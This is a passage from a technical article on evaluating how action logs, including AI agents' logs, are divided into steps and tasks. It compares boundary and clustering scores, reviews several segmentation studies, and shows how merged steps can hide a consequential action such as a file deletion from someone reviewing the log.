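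But the early boundary also scores 0.83, although it moves the permanent deletion into the email step. Partial credit for near misses assumes that one unit at the edge of a segment matters little. That is usually reasonable for text, where moving a sentence into the next section rarely changes what a reader believes. In an action log, the last event of a step may be the one that matters most. Three of the four reference steps in the invoice run end with a consequential action: accepting the terms, deleting the files and sending the message. Steps often end this way because the earlier events tend to prepare for the one that completes the step. A boundary placed one event too early moves that final event into the next step.

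### Scores that compare whole steps

Researchers who divide video into actions, such as the stages of a recipe, often use two other scores that compare labelled segments instead of boundaries.

Segment-overlap F1 measures the overlap between two segments by dividing the length they share by the total length they cover. An automatic segment counts as correct if it has the same label as a reference segment and their overlap reaches a threshold, commonly 10%, 25% or 50%. Each reference segment can be matched only once. The merged step covers events 4–8 and has the download label. It and the reference download share two events and together cover five, so their overlap is 40%, which passes at a threshold of 25% but fails at 50%.

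The edit score depends only on the order of the labels, not on how long each segment lasts. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of labels into the other, divides by the number of labels in the longer list and subtracts the result from 1. The merge lacks one of four labels, so it scores 0.75.

The table gives every score for the four versions, assuming that the late and early versions keep the reference labels and that the second half of the divided email step gets a new label, such as "Send the message".

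| Score | Merge | Late boundary | Early boundary | Extra boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact F1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Pk, k = 2 (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| WindowDiff, k = 2 (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Boundary similarity | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Segment-overlap F1 at 50% | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Edit score | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

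The two video scores penalize the merge most clearly, but they give the early boundary full marks. They also require labels from a fixed list. Most summaries of action logs use free text, so someone would first have to decide whether "Clean up Downloads" and "Delete old installers" are the same label.

No score in the table distinguishes the late boundary from the early one, because the scores are calculated only from positions and labels, not from what the misplaced event did. A researcher who cares about the deletion has to check separately which step contains it.

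### Allowing for granularity

A program can also score badly because it divides the log into longer or shorter segments than the annotators did. In *When F1 Fails*, Coen (2025) proposes reporting several numbers together so that readers can distinguish a difference in segment length from misplaced boundaries. The paper is about conversations, but the measures apply to any sequence.

The first score is an F1 that accepts a boundary within one position of a real one. The second is a density ratio, the number of automatic boundaries divided by the number in the reference. The other two, purity and coverage, compare segments. Purity measures how far each automatic step stays inside one reference step. It is calculated by finding the largest number of events each automatic step shares with any single reference step, adding these numbers up and dividing by the length of the log. Coverage is the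 same calculation with the automatic and reference steps swapped.

| Version | Tolerant F1 | Density ratio | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Late boundary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Early boundary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Extra boundary | 0.86 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The merge lowers purity but leaves coverage perfect, and the extra boundary does the reverse. Purity is therefore useful for detecting unrelated events that share a label. But it counts every event equally, so moving one deletion into the wrong step in a log of 121 events lowers it by less than 0.01.

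A tolerance of one event is also very generous when steps are short. In the invoice run, 8 of the 11 possible boundaries lie within one event of a real one, so a boundary placed at random would count as correct 73% of the time.

Coen shows how much the number of boundaries can affect a ranking. On TIAGE, a set of chats with marked topic shifts, evenly spaced boundaries scored a tolerant F1 of 0.633 when each chat was given as many as its reference. TextTiling, an established method that analyses the words, scored 0.628, and a newer method based on a language model scored 0.409. TextTiling placed 1.84 times as many boundaries as the reference, and the newer method placed 0.58 times as many. But on another set, DialSeg711, even spacing scored 0.481 and TextTiling scored 0.613.

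Coen also kept one model's boundary scores fixed and varied only the threshold for accepting a boundary. Changing the threshold affected the tolerant F1 more than switching methods did. Evaluators should therefore compare two summarizers of action logs at similar numbers of steps. Otherwise, one may score higher only because its default step size is closer to the annotators'.

### Act2Intention: perfect scores on phone logs

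An exact score can look very good if the reference follows a simple rule. In *Act2Intention*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can divide a phone log into intentions, such as ordering a coffee or checking the weather. A smartphone manufacturer recorded 90 participants in March and April 2024. The real logs contain 13,149 intentions and about 134,500 actions, roughly ten per intention. Yan and colleagues added about 59,000 generated intentions for training but tested only on real ones.

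The model receives a short description of each action and returns labeled groups of actions. Group accuracy is the share of groups whose first and last actions both match the reference exactly. On the invoice run, the merge, the late boundary and the early boundary each leave two of the four groups unmatched, for a score of 50%, while the extra boundary leaves one unmatched, for 75%. The printed formula gives the merge a lower score because it compares the first automatic group with the first reference group, the second with the second and so on. After a merge, every later group is compared with the wrong reference group, and the score falls to 25%.

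| Model | Familiar users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 100% | 92.5% |
| Deepseek-7B, fine-tuned | 100% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 97.3% | 84.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, not fine-tuned | 12.1% | 10.1% |

The fine-tuned models were trained on the benchmark's own data, including earlier logs from the familiar users. GPT-4o had no such training and scored 20.1% on those users. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are old models, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

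The 100% result is less impressive because of how the manufacturer collected the reference. Whenever the phone detected a switch to another app, the recorder asked the participant what they intended to do in that app. It then gathered actions until the next switch and stored them as one unit. The boundaries therefore came from app switches rather than from the participants' intentions. Two unrelated errands in one app would be stored as one unit, and one errand across two apps would be stored as two. Two annotators who applied the same rule to the invoice run would have a kappa of 1.

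The input also makes app switches easy to find. Each description begins with the name of the app's software package, then gives the action and its purpose. A few lines of code that start a new group whenever the name changes might therefore score close to 100% without using any information about what the user wanted. Yan and colleagues don't report such a baseline, so group accuracy can't show how well the models inferred intentions.

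Some other results fit this explanation. A version of Qwen trained only on generated data, with invented users and actions that another model carried out, still reached 95.7%. That score is less surprising if the boundaries depended on the names of apps than if they depended on the habits of real people. The explanation would also account for the low scores without fine-tuning, because the instructions list the user's intent, the application and continuity in time as factors to consider, but don't include a rule to cut at every switch. A model that reasonably kept a restaurant search and the taxi ride there together would lose two groups.

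The drop on new users is harder to explain this way, because a simple rule about app names should work equally well for everyone. The fine-tuned models may also have learned something about particular apps or people, or they may apply the rule unreliably to apps they have rarely seen. Sequence length also had some effect. Models trained on sequences of five intentions scored at least 95% on sequences of one to five, but 91.9% on sequences of ten.

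A better test of understanding would use boundaries inside a single app, where the app name doesn't change. Researchers could also remove the app names from the descriptions and see how far the scores fall. Even the models that grouped perfectly often wrote labels that were too general.

### Where boundaries go wrong in real sessions

Boundaries between single actions, such as taps in a screen recording, are easier to define than boundaries between steps. *ViBR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that watches videos of software bugs on Android phones and repeats the actions that led to them. The system first has to find where one tap, scroll or text entry ends and the next begins. It converts each frame into a list of numbers that represents the frame's content and layout, then compares consecutive frames. A sharp drop in similarity suggests a tap, and a drop followed by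 a gradual recovery suggests a scroll.

ViBR reached a precision of 0.87, a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.86 on 75 recordings with 834 actions. A boundary counted as correct if it was within five frames of the real one, about a sixth of a second at 30 frames per second. The best earlier tool, GIFdroid, had an F1 of 0.82. TransNetV2, which detects scene changes in ordinary video, scored 0.41, because a change of screen looks little like a change of scene in a film.

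GPT-4o scored 0.34 on the same recordings, with a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 0.55. The density ratio is recall divided by precision, so GPT-4o placed about 2.2 boundaries for every real one. ViBR's ratio is close to 1, so its remaining errors are mostly in where it places boundaries, not how many it places.

Feng and colleagues found that ViBR sometimes split one action into two when a page loaded slowly, with one segment for the change of screen and another for the late content. Advertisements and playing videos also changed the picture enough to look like user actions. An action log avoids these errors because it records each click directly, but the errors can recur if a program groups the logged events by differences between screenshots, as Wang and colleagues did for their initial segmentation.

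Boundaries between steps are misplaced for different reasons. In Task Model Induction, GPT-5.5 found fewer subgoal boundaries supported by the log where people were correcting errors or exploring. The full results from Jiang and colleagues also cover other kinds of irregular work and the accuracy of the step descriptions. They counted a subgoal under a type of behavior if that behavior made up more than a third of it.

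| Type of work | Sessions with it | Boundaries supported | Step descriptions accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward work | – | 79.0% | 79.9% |
| Task switching | 61% | 67.4% | 71.1% |
| Trial and error | 66% | 65.7% | 77.6% |
| Backtracking or revision | 53% | 60.6% | 84.8% |
| Exploratory search | 87% | 60.2% | 66.7% |
| Error correction | 89% | 59.6% | 66.7% |
| Redundant repetition | 84% | 55.0% | 78.5% |

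Boundaries were worse for every kind of irregular work, and most sessions contained several kinds. The differences between neighbouring rows may not mean much, since some are based on few cases, such as the 34 episodes of backtracking. The drop from straightforward work is much larger, at 19 percentage points for error correction and 24 for repetition.

Descriptions sometimes stayed accurate when the boundaries got worse. They were almost as accurate during redundant repetition as in straightforward work, and more accurate during backtracking. If someone checks the same five files twice, it is easy to describe the checking but hard to decide where the first round ends, or whether both rounds belong in one step. A correct description therefore doesn't guarantee that the step starts and ends in the right place. Both boundaries and descriptions were less reliable in error correction, where someone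 overseeing an agent would most want to know which attempt succeeded.

Task Model Induction builds one outline of a task from the user's goals and another from the order of the work, then combines them. Some boundary errors come from this last stage. Jiang and colleagues found that misplaced boundaries were the main error left after it, affecting about 12% of the items in the combined outline.

The percentages depend heavily on the judge. Across all types of work, GPT-5.5 accepted the boundaries of 66.7% of subgoals and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 82.7%. This 16-point gap is nearly as large as the drop during error correction, so comparing types of work under one judge is more informative than any single percentage.

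These judgments also measure something different from the scores above, because there was no reference segmentation. The judge looked at where each subgoal started and ended, and a boundary missing from the middle doesn't change either point. In the invoice run, the merged step starts at event 4, where the first of two reference steps starts, and ends at event 8, where the second ends, so it could pass this check despite the deleted boundary between them.

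## Too many steps or too few

A summary can have fewer steps than the reference and still be sound. These two versions of the invoice run each have three steps instead of four:

| Version | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Events 1–5, getting the invoice from the portal | Events 6–8, clearing out Downloads | Events 9–12, emailing the invoice |
| Merge | Events 1–3, signing in | Events 4–8, downloading the invoice | Events 9–12, emailing the invoice |

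Each version leaves out one of the reference's three boundaries, and both have an exact F1 of 0.80, a WindowDiff of 0.20 and a purity of 0.83. But the first step of the coarse version serves one purpose, because the agent signed in to get the invoice. The other version combines downloading an invoice with clearing out a folder, which are unrelated tasks.

A coarse step is reasonable if all its events serve one purpose and its label covers what happened. For events 1–5, "Download the August invoice after accepting new billing terms" would meet both conditions, but "Download the invoice" would fail the second because it leaves out the terms.

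A label can also cover a step that serves two purposes, such as "Download the August invoice and permanently delete twelve files". This is clumsy, but it mentions the deletion, so it is good enough for someone checking an agent's work. A researcher counting how often people tidy their folders, however, needs the clean-up to be a separate step.

The right amount of detail depends on the reader. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues describe three screen-reader users who converted a file in a spreadsheet program. One pressed F12 to open the Save As dialog and finished in 42 actions. Another went through the File menu and took 70, and the third moved through the menu item by item and took 100. MAP gives all three the same method label, which is accurate and enough for a reader who only wants to know what happened to the file, but a designer who wants to make the program easier to use needs the more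 detailed level below that label.

Finer steps aren't always more informative. In one task, the logs of blind and sighted users had a similarity of 82.3 out of 100 when compared by clicks and keypresses, but only 42.1 when compared by method. The sighted users also checked their results and dismissed parts of the interface, and these extra aims were hard to see among similar-looking clicks.

### The cost of a split and the cost of a merge

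A needless split makes a summary slower to read. If the email in the invoice run becomes "Write the message" and "Send the message", the reader has one more line to read but loses no information. Many such splits can hide the overall aim, because the reader has to work out which lines belong together. A patient reader can still do this, because the information is all there.

Wrongly merging two steps hides information from the reader. If a folder deletion is merged into a step described only as downloading an invoice, the reader can't learn about the deletion without opening the group, and has no reason to open it. The harm depends little on how many events are hidden, because one deleted folder can matter more than fifty scrolls.

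This difference affects what a program should do when it is unsure about a boundary. Suppose that the boundary is real with probability p, that a needless split costs s, and that a wrong merge costs m. Splitting has the lower expected cost when:

p > s / (s + m)

If a wrong merge is nine times as bad as a needless split, the program should split whenever the chance of a real boundary is above 10%. Tuning for exact F1 can instead make the program split less often. In the earlier example, it meant leaving out an uncertain boundary unless the chance of placing it exactly right was above 40%.

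The formula assumes that every split does the same small amount of harm, which stops being true in a long list. A reader given 121 lines for a log of 121 events will probably skim and may miss the deletion, even though it has its own line.

Some people want coarse steps because they remove details that could identify who produced a log. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues tested whether a classifier could identify which of 18 users and agents had produced a log. It was right 43.3% of the time with MAP's second level, which describes what each action did to the interface, and 13.0% with the method level. Chance would give 5.6%. Method labels may therefore make logs safer to share, though the researchers note that a lower score does not guarantee privacy.

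### MAP's grouping errors

When MAP's method labels disagree with a person's, the cause is usually the grouping. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues inspected 136 errors at the method level:

| Error | Share of the 136 |
|---|---|
| Shifted boundary | 38.2% |
| Two or more of the annotator's steps merged | 36.8% |
| One of the annotator's steps split | 18.4% |
| Right boundaries, wrong method label | 6.6% |

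Merges were twice as common as splits. The model's instructions probably contribute, since they rule out starting a new step for menus, dialogs, corrections or retries. They also include an example answer in which adding a video to a presentation takes four steps: opening the folder, copying the video, opening the presentation and pasting the video in. But the human annotators also followed written segmentation rules, so the model may have applied similar rules more broadly than they did.

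Some of the merges are choices of granularity. In one log, someone opened a browser, dismissed it, switched to another browser and searched. MAP merged these events into one search step, while the reference had several steps. All the events led up to the search, and few readers would need to know about the abandoned browser. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues accept either division as reasonable and attribute such cases more often to differences in granularity than to confusion between unrelated methods. The percentages don't show how many merges were harmless in this way.

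A boundary error also lowers label accuracy, because MAP's evaluation compares the label on every action. Each action takes the label of its step, so an action on the wrong side of a boundary usually gets the wrong label. In the invoice run, placing the boundary after event 6 instead of event 5 mislabels one of the twelve events. Merging the clean-up into the download mislabels three events and lowers label accuracy to 75%, even though "download" is a good label for events 4 and 5.

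Scores can vary widely from log to log. On five human logs from the AgentNet dataset, the method labels matched the reference for an average of 73.9% of actions, with a standard deviation of 41.7 percentage points. These logs averaged only about 40 actions, so one long, badly grouped stretch could account for most of a log's errors.

Like the annotators' kappa, the same calculation doesn't detect when a summary merges two separate edits in one document into a single step.

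Describing single actions more accurately would probably not fix the errors in grouping them. MAP made method-level errors on 37.3% of the actions it had described correctly at the level below and 36.2% of those it had described incorrectly.

### When coarse steps score better

Jiang and colleagues found both kinds of error in Task Model Induction. The outline based on the user's goals often split repeated attempts at one goal into several parts. The outline based on the order of the work tended to merge work on different goals into one long sequence. When the two were combined, evidence from the second outline corrected the boundaries of 64.5% of the parts in the first, and evidence from the first corrected 21.9% of those in the second.

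The system also made needless splits one level up, where it sorts activities into tasks. In a test on artificially mixed sessions, the most common error was treating a phase of a task, such as cleaning data before analysing it, as a separate task. This affected 6.8% of the labels in a hand-checked sample. About a third of these cases involved personal browsing unrelated to the assigned task, which it seems reasonable to treat as a separate task.

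Jiang and colleagues also compared the full system with three simpler ways of making a summary. In direct generation, a language model writes the finished outline in a single pass. Joint induction builds the two outlines together in one pass instead of separately. The third is a workflow summary made with the tools of Wang and colleagues. GPT-5.5 judged each goal, or node, on five criteria, including whether it grouped activities with one recognizable objective, overlapped with its neighbours and was at a useful level of detail.

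| Method | Nodes per session | Coherent | No overlap | Useful level of detail | Passed all five checks | Fully valid nodes per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 3.8 | 87.0% | 58.2% | 96.6% | 27.4% | 1.1 |
| Joint induction | 8.6 | 99.1% | 81.2% | 95.4% | 70.2% | 6.0 |
| Full system | 19.5 | 85.7% | 94.9% | 86.5% | 59.0% | 11.5 |
| Workflow summary | 106.7 | 65.7% | 4.9% | 18.4% | 0.9% | 0.9 |

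Joint induction looks more coherent than the full system, but it produces fewer than half as many nodes. Jiang and colleagues inspected the full system's incoherent nodes and found that they mostly covered messy work: repeated repairs, finding one's place again after an interruption, and preparation such as signing in. The full system gives this work its own nodes, which fail the coherence check because the work has no clear product. Joint induction includes the same work in broader nodes that pass the check.

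Combining steps can raise the score, as an invented example shows. A session has eight tidy stretches and two messy ones that are hard to describe. One program gives each stretch its own step, passes on the tidy ones and fails on the messy ones, so it scores 80%. Another program combines each messy stretch with a tidy neighbour and labels the result after the tidy part. If the judge accepts these broad labels, all eight of its steps pass and it scores 100%, even though it no longer reports the messy stretches.

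In the invoice run, the agent accepted the billing terms while signing in. A broad step includes this kind of preparation without mentioning it.

The loss did not show up in a separate coverage score, which rates on a five-point scale whether the goals represent all the main phases of the task. Joint induction scored 4.40 and the full system scored 4.34. A broad node can represent a phase while leaving out most of what happened in it. Joint induction's step descriptions were less accurate than the full system's under GPT-5.5 (56.0% against 74.9%), but almost equally accurate under Claude Sonnet 5 (87.3% against 87.8%).

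The workflow summary had too many steps. It listed more than 100, but most repeated one another or described the same activities, and fewer than one in five was at a useful level of detail.

Jiang and colleagues prefer to count fully valid nodes, and the full system does best on this measure under both judges. But a count favours long lists just as a percentage favours short ones, so neither is safe to report alone. Under Claude Sonnet 5, only 8.4% of the workflow summary's nodes were fully valid, but it had so many nodes that this came to 8.9 per session, compared with 5.1 for joint induction.

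### How one bad group affects others

Task Model Induction never splits activities it has wrongly merged, but a goal that covers the wrong stretch of work can do more damage because the system places smaller goals beneath it. Errors in building the goal outline directly affected only about 4% of nodes, but 83% of the children of a wrongly scoped goal failed, compared with 24% of other children.

The merged step in the invoice run would be such a parent. If "Download the invoice" covers events 4–8, its children include selecting twelve files and deleting them. A child label may describe the deletion accurately and still fail, because deleting old installers doesn't help download an invoice. The model may instead misdescribe the deletion as preparation for the download to make it fit the parent, which would be worse for the reader.

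The parent may not be responsible for the whole gap between 83% and 24%. One of the checks is whether the children advance the parent's goal, so sound children can fail if the parent is wrong. A confusing stretch of work may also produce a bad parent and bad children without one causing the other.

Errors in describing individual steps mostly did not spread to other parts of the outline. In one of the 38 sessions, however, the system sorted the activities into the wrong tasks, and most of that session's nodes failed. A reviewer with limited time should therefore check the top of an outline first.

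### The dispute over folded file reads

In February 2026, users of coding agents argued publicly about how much detail the agents should show. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had listed each file it read, along with the number of lines. The software company Tessl reported that month that an update had replaced the list with a count of the files and moved the details behind a keyboard shortcut. Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.20, published in late January, mention "collapsed read/search groups".

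*Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down* (WXLCKNO, 2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, drew 393 comments. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing there as bcherny, explained why the team had changed the display. He wrote that the first version of Claude Code could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, while the current one often ran for minutes, hours or days. Users had complained that the output was overwhelming, and a terminal window has little room for it. The team tested the new display internally for over a month, and Cherny wrote that most users preferred it, without giving figures.

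The developers who objected mostly wanted the file names back, not the full output. One commenter, steinnes, had used the names to decide when to interrupt the agent and give it more context. btown, a chief technology officer, explained that files containing the word "payment" can belong to unrelated parts of a large business. btown could tell from the first few names whether the agent was looking in the right place, and then turn to other work. Wowfunhappy asked what use it was to know that the agent had read two files.

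Cherny acknowledged that the change had "missed the mark for a subset of our users". The team changed the existing verbose mode to show file paths and moved its more detailed output behind the shortcut. Cherny later agreed that the mode should have had a new name, since people who remembered the old mode expected a lot of text. Some developers still wanted file names to appear by default.

Several reads in a row often serve one purpose, so folding them into one line is a sensible way to shorten a long log. But "Read 3 files" is a poor label, because readers can't tell from it whether Claude Code read the right files. *Show File in Collapsed Read*, a third-party modification, keeps the folded line and adds the file names in brackets. According to its documentation, Claude Code showed the names during the read but discarded them when the line collapsed. With more than three files, the modification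 shows only the last file's name and the number of others, so it helps less in the very long runs that concerned Cherny.

The dispute doesn't show how many users each design suits. People satisfied with a display rarely join a thread about it, and Cherny gave no data for the claim about the majority.

Users of Cursor, another coding tool, made similar complaints. The January bug report *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat* describes how the chat stopped showing a file's name once the agent had read it, and a reply confirmed the problem. In July, a user complained in *Code changes made when building a plan are hidden in chat* that Cursor collapsed an agent's edits under a line that showed only how long the agent had worked. Hiding edits is more serious than hiding the names of files read, because edits change the user's files.

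Developers of these tools haven't settled on a common default. In April, jwhelangoog (2026), in *feat(cli): refine tool output formatting for compact mode*, removed lists of files and search matches from the compact view of Google's Gemini CLI to make it shorter. goose's *Adjusting Tool Output Verbosity* describes a default that shows only which tool the agent used, and recommends the detailed style for debugging. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design* lists the detailed view as the default in Qwen Code.

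### Groups inside groups

If a summary groups steps in nested levels, it doesn't have to show every reader the same amount of detail. MAP links each goal to its methods and actions, and Task Model Induction produces a tree of goals. Coding tools have also moved toward letting readers choose how much detail they see. In the current version of Claude Code, clicking a collapsed result shows the full output and clicking again closes it, according to Anthropic's documentation.

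Nesting steps makes needless splits much less of a problem. "Write the message" and "Send the message" can sit under "Email the August invoice to Priya", where only readers who want the detail will see them. Nesting also lets readers recover details lost in a merge. If a deletion is merged into a larger step, for example, it is still listed under that step.

But nesting saves time only if the top labels show which groups are safe to leave closed. If one of 20 groups contains a problem and the labels don't show which, a reader who opens them in random order will have to open 10 or 11 on average to find it. A reader who wants to be sure there is no problem has to open all 20, and so reads the whole log.

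A misplaced boundary between top-level steps can also make the lower levels misleading. Suppose a nested summary puts the deletion in the email step. A reader who wants to check the clean-up opens "Clear out Downloads", finds that the agent opened the folder and selected twelve files, and sees no deletion. The reader could reasonably conclude that the files are still there, even though every label in that group is accurate.

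Nesting also can't bring together work that is separated in the log, such as the download and the email, if every group has to consist of consecutive events.

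## Separate tasks merged because their actions alternate

Formally, the contiguity assumption is a rule about any three events in time order, i < j < k. If g(i) is the group that contains event i, the rule is:

if g(i) = g(k), then g(j) = g(i)

In words, when two events share a group, everything between them belongs to that group too.

In the invoice run, the email task occupies events 1–5 and 9–12, and the clean-up occupies events 6–8. If a program puts events 5 and 9 in one group, the rule requires it to include events 6–8 too. The program must therefore either split the email task in two or group the clean-up with it.

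Splitting the task in two is the safer error because the deletion keeps its own group. But the summary then lists three tasks when the user asked for two, and the reader has to notice that the first and last belong together. The rule causes this problem only for whole tasks, because each of the four reference steps is an unbroken run of actions.

Requiring each task's events to be contiguous makes grouping much simpler, because a list of boundaries then fully describes a grouping. A log of 12 events has 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible groupings under this rule and 4,213,597 without it. Boundary scores also depend on the rule, since they measure where groups start and end but not whether the events after a boundary resume an earlier task or begin a new one.

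The rule probably does little harm to MAP, because each of the 540 recordings that Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues compared shows one person or agent doing one assigned task. During an ordinary working day, people often alternate between tasks.

### How often people switch tasks

González and Mark (2004), in *Constant, Constant, Multi-tasking Craziness*, observed 14 analysts, developers and managers at an investment management company for three days each, timing every action to the second. They sorted the work into "working spheres", sets of related activities with a common goal, such as documenting a software module. People worked in about ten spheres a day and spent 33.5 minutes on each, but only about 11.5 minutes at a stretch, so a typical sphere was split into about three stretches. Ignoring disruptions of less than two minutes raised the average stretch only to 12 minutes 18 seconds.

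*No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) reported on 24 people at the same company, 14 of them from the team in the earlier study. Work from another sphere interrupted 57% of the stretches of work. People returned to 77% of the interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and work in 2.26 other spheres. A summary that divides the log into contiguous segments would have to either separate the resumed work from its beginning or include everything in between.

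These rates come from one company more than 20 years ago, and they don't translate directly to computer logs. Many of the interruptions were visits and phone calls, which leave a gap in a log instead of another task's events. The observers also had information that a log lacks, because they overheard conversations and asked people about unclear activities at the end of the day. Even so, González and Mark couldn't match 15.8% of the activities to any sphere.

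Screen recordings show faster switching, though part of it is an artifact of the recorder. *Activity Frames* (Iyamu, 2026) analysed 43 days of its author's screen activity and found 17,514 stretches in a single application or website, with a median length of 0.5 minutes. About half of the stretches under a minute contained only one snapshot, usually of an application the user was passing through on the way to another. Without single-snapshot stretches, the median was 0.9 minutes.

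An earlier version of Iyamu's analysis combined activity on both monitors into one stream, which lowered the median to 0.3 minutes. In a combined stream, someone reading on one screen and typing on the other would seem to switch constantly. Switching applications also doesn't always mean switching tasks, since the email task in the invoice run uses both a browser and a mail program.

### Interleaved searches

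Search logs give more direct evidence because a person typed each entry for a purpose. In *Beyond the Session Timeout*, Jones and Klinkner (2008) had annotators read 8,226 Yahoo queries, which 312 people had made over three days. The annotators assigned each query to a goal, such as finding a car battery, and each goal to a broader mission, such as car maintenance.

People mixed 16% of goals and 17% of missions with others or came back to them later. A goal with only one query can't be interrupted, so the share is higher among goals with more than one query. One person searched for hiking trails in San Francisco, looked up a nature reserve, returned to the general search, looked up two other places and then returned to the general search again. Jones and Klinkner did not measure how well their annotators agreed, so the percentages depend on the annotators' sense of where one goal ends and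 another begins.

Jones and Klinkner then trained classifiers to decide whether two neighbouring queries belong to different tasks (finding boundaries) and whether any two queries from the same person, however far apart, belong to the same task (untangling tasks).

| Question | Pairs of queries | Score for always giving the commoner answer | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a new goal start here? | 7,914 | 54.2% | 93.0% |
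| Do these queries share a goal? | 305,946 | 90.9% | 97.2% |
| Does a new mission start here? | 7,914 | 70.9% | 90.8% |
| Do these queries share a mission? | 305,946 | 67.5% | 88.8% |

The classifier scored highest on shared goals, at 97.2%, but answering "no" every time would score 90.9%. The classifier removed about 69% of the errors left by that strategy, compared with 85% for goal boundaries. Jones and Klinkner conclude that matching interleaved queries is harder than finding boundaries.

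Time alone did not help decide whether two queries shared a goal. A classifier that used only the interval between them scored 90.9%, the same as always answering "no", while one that compared their spelling scored 95.3%. In one case in the log, a user switched to a new goal in three seconds, but queries for the same goal were often minutes apart. A program that separates tasks therefore needs to compare what the events are about. In the invoice run, the name of the attached file would connect event 11 to the download at event 5.

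### Agents with several unfinished tasks

Agents' logs can also alternate between tasks if users add requests before earlier ones are finished. Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Switch-SWE*, tested coding agents in sessions with five unfinished tasks from the same software project. One task, A, counted toward the score, and requests for the others interrupted it. A session might follow this order:

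A₁ B₁ C₁ D₁ E₁ A₂ B₂ C₂ D₂ E₂ A₃ A(submit)

Removing everything that doesn't belong to A leaves A₁ A₂ A₃ A(submit), the same requests in the same order as in an uninterrupted session. Chang and colleagues call this operation a projection. Summarizing a log by task requires the same operation on its events. A program that can only group consecutive events would need 11 groups to keep these five tasks apart.

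The seven agents completed task A less often when other tasks interrupted it. The drop averaged 11.5 percentage points and ranged from 6.0 to 15.0. The agents sometimes confused the requirements of different tasks, which could make the logs harder to sort by task, because an edit to task A's files might carry out a requirement of task B. Otherwise, the logs should be easy to sort, since each task has its own folder.

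*CORPGEN* (2026) tests computer-use agents with about a dozen or more office tasks at once, in sessions of up to six hours. Both sets of sessions were built for testing, so they don't show how often people give agents several tasks in everyday use.

### How Task Model Induction untangles tasks

Task Model Induction describes the events, groups them into activities, and then sorts the activities into tasks. A task's activities do not have to be consecutive. Jiang and colleagues give each task a profile containing a short summary of its goal and a list of identifiers that recur in it, such as file names, projects and people.

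The system starts with no tasks and processes the activities in time order. A language model compares each activity with the existing profiles and, without calculating a distance, either assigns it to the closest task or opens a new one. The model then updates the task's profile, so that its identifiers come to include the different names the task appears under. In one recorded session, for example, the same website appeared as a folder called study-frontend and as the address review-trial.web.app.

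The model is instructed to group actions by shared objective more than by closeness in time. An interruption or a change of application doesn't by itself start a new task, and a message belongs to the task it is about, not to a general "communication" task.

Sorting activities one at a time can still split a task, especially after a long interruption or a gradual change of direction. When the log ends, a merging pass compares all the tasks and combines those with the same objective.

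On the invoice run, the system might work like this:

1. Events 1–5 form an activity about getting the invoice. It opens the first task, with the supplier's name and the file name as identifiers.
2. Events 6–8 form an activity about deleting old installers. Nothing in the first profile matches this objective, so it opens a new task.
3. Events 9–12 form an activity about emailing the invoice to Priya. The message is about the invoice, so the activity joins the first task.

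The merging pass could undo this. Its instructions include the sentence "Tiny opportunistic one-off roots may be absorbed into a nearby substantive root", where "root" means a task. This applies only if the small task has no lasting objective of its own. The clean-up is one activity with three events, and the model's input doesn't include the user's request for it. The model could well treat it as a tiny one-off and merge it into the email task, which would hide the deletion again.

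That instruction makes sense for learning how people carry out a task, since a brief detour adds nothing to the procedure, but it is risky for checking an agent's work.

### The test on 126 mixed logs

To test the sorting, Jiang and colleagues made mixed logs from 38 recordings of people doing 15 office tasks. For each log, they chose between 2 and 15 tasks, took one recording of each, cut every recording into two, three or four pieces and shuffled the pieces together. They made three logs for each combination of task count and piece count, 126 in total. Because they knew which recording each piece came from, they could compare the system's grouping with the true one.

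They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It considers every possible pair of activities and checks whether the two groupings treat the pair alike:

ARI = (S − E) / ((T + P)/2 − E)

T is the number of pairs that share a task in the true grouping, P is the number that share one in the program's grouping, and S is the number that share one in both. E, the value of S expected by chance, is T × P divided by the total number of pairs. An ARI of 1 means the groupings are identical, and a value near 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

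| Pieces per task | Mean ARI | Average error in number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.975 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.968 | 0.64 |
| All logs | 0.974 | 0.48 |

The scores are high, even though the tasks were not easy to tell apart by their tools. The lowest average for any combination was 0.902, for three tasks in four pieces each. Of the pairs of tasks in the same log, 96.7% shared an application, and 70.4% shared one that wasn't a browser or system utility.

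The shuffling made the logs unlike real work in two ways. It could put the end of a recording before its beginning, which may have made some tasks harder to follow. It could also put two pieces of the same task side by side, since the published procedure has no rule against this. With two tasks in two pieces each, a third of the possible orders don't alternate between tasks. The effect is small in the larger logs. With 15 tasks in four pieces each, an average of only about 3 of the 59 joins connect pieces of the same task.

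### A lost task with a score of 0.93

The ARI gives small tasks very little weight because it counts pairs of activities. If a log contains three tasks with 60, 37 and 3 activities, and a program merges the smallest into the largest, its groups have 63 and 37 activities.

- The true grouping has T = 1,770 + 666 + 3 = 2,439 pairs that share a task.
- The program's grouping has P = 1,953 + 666 = 2,619.
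- The merge separates no pair that belongs together, so S = 2,439.
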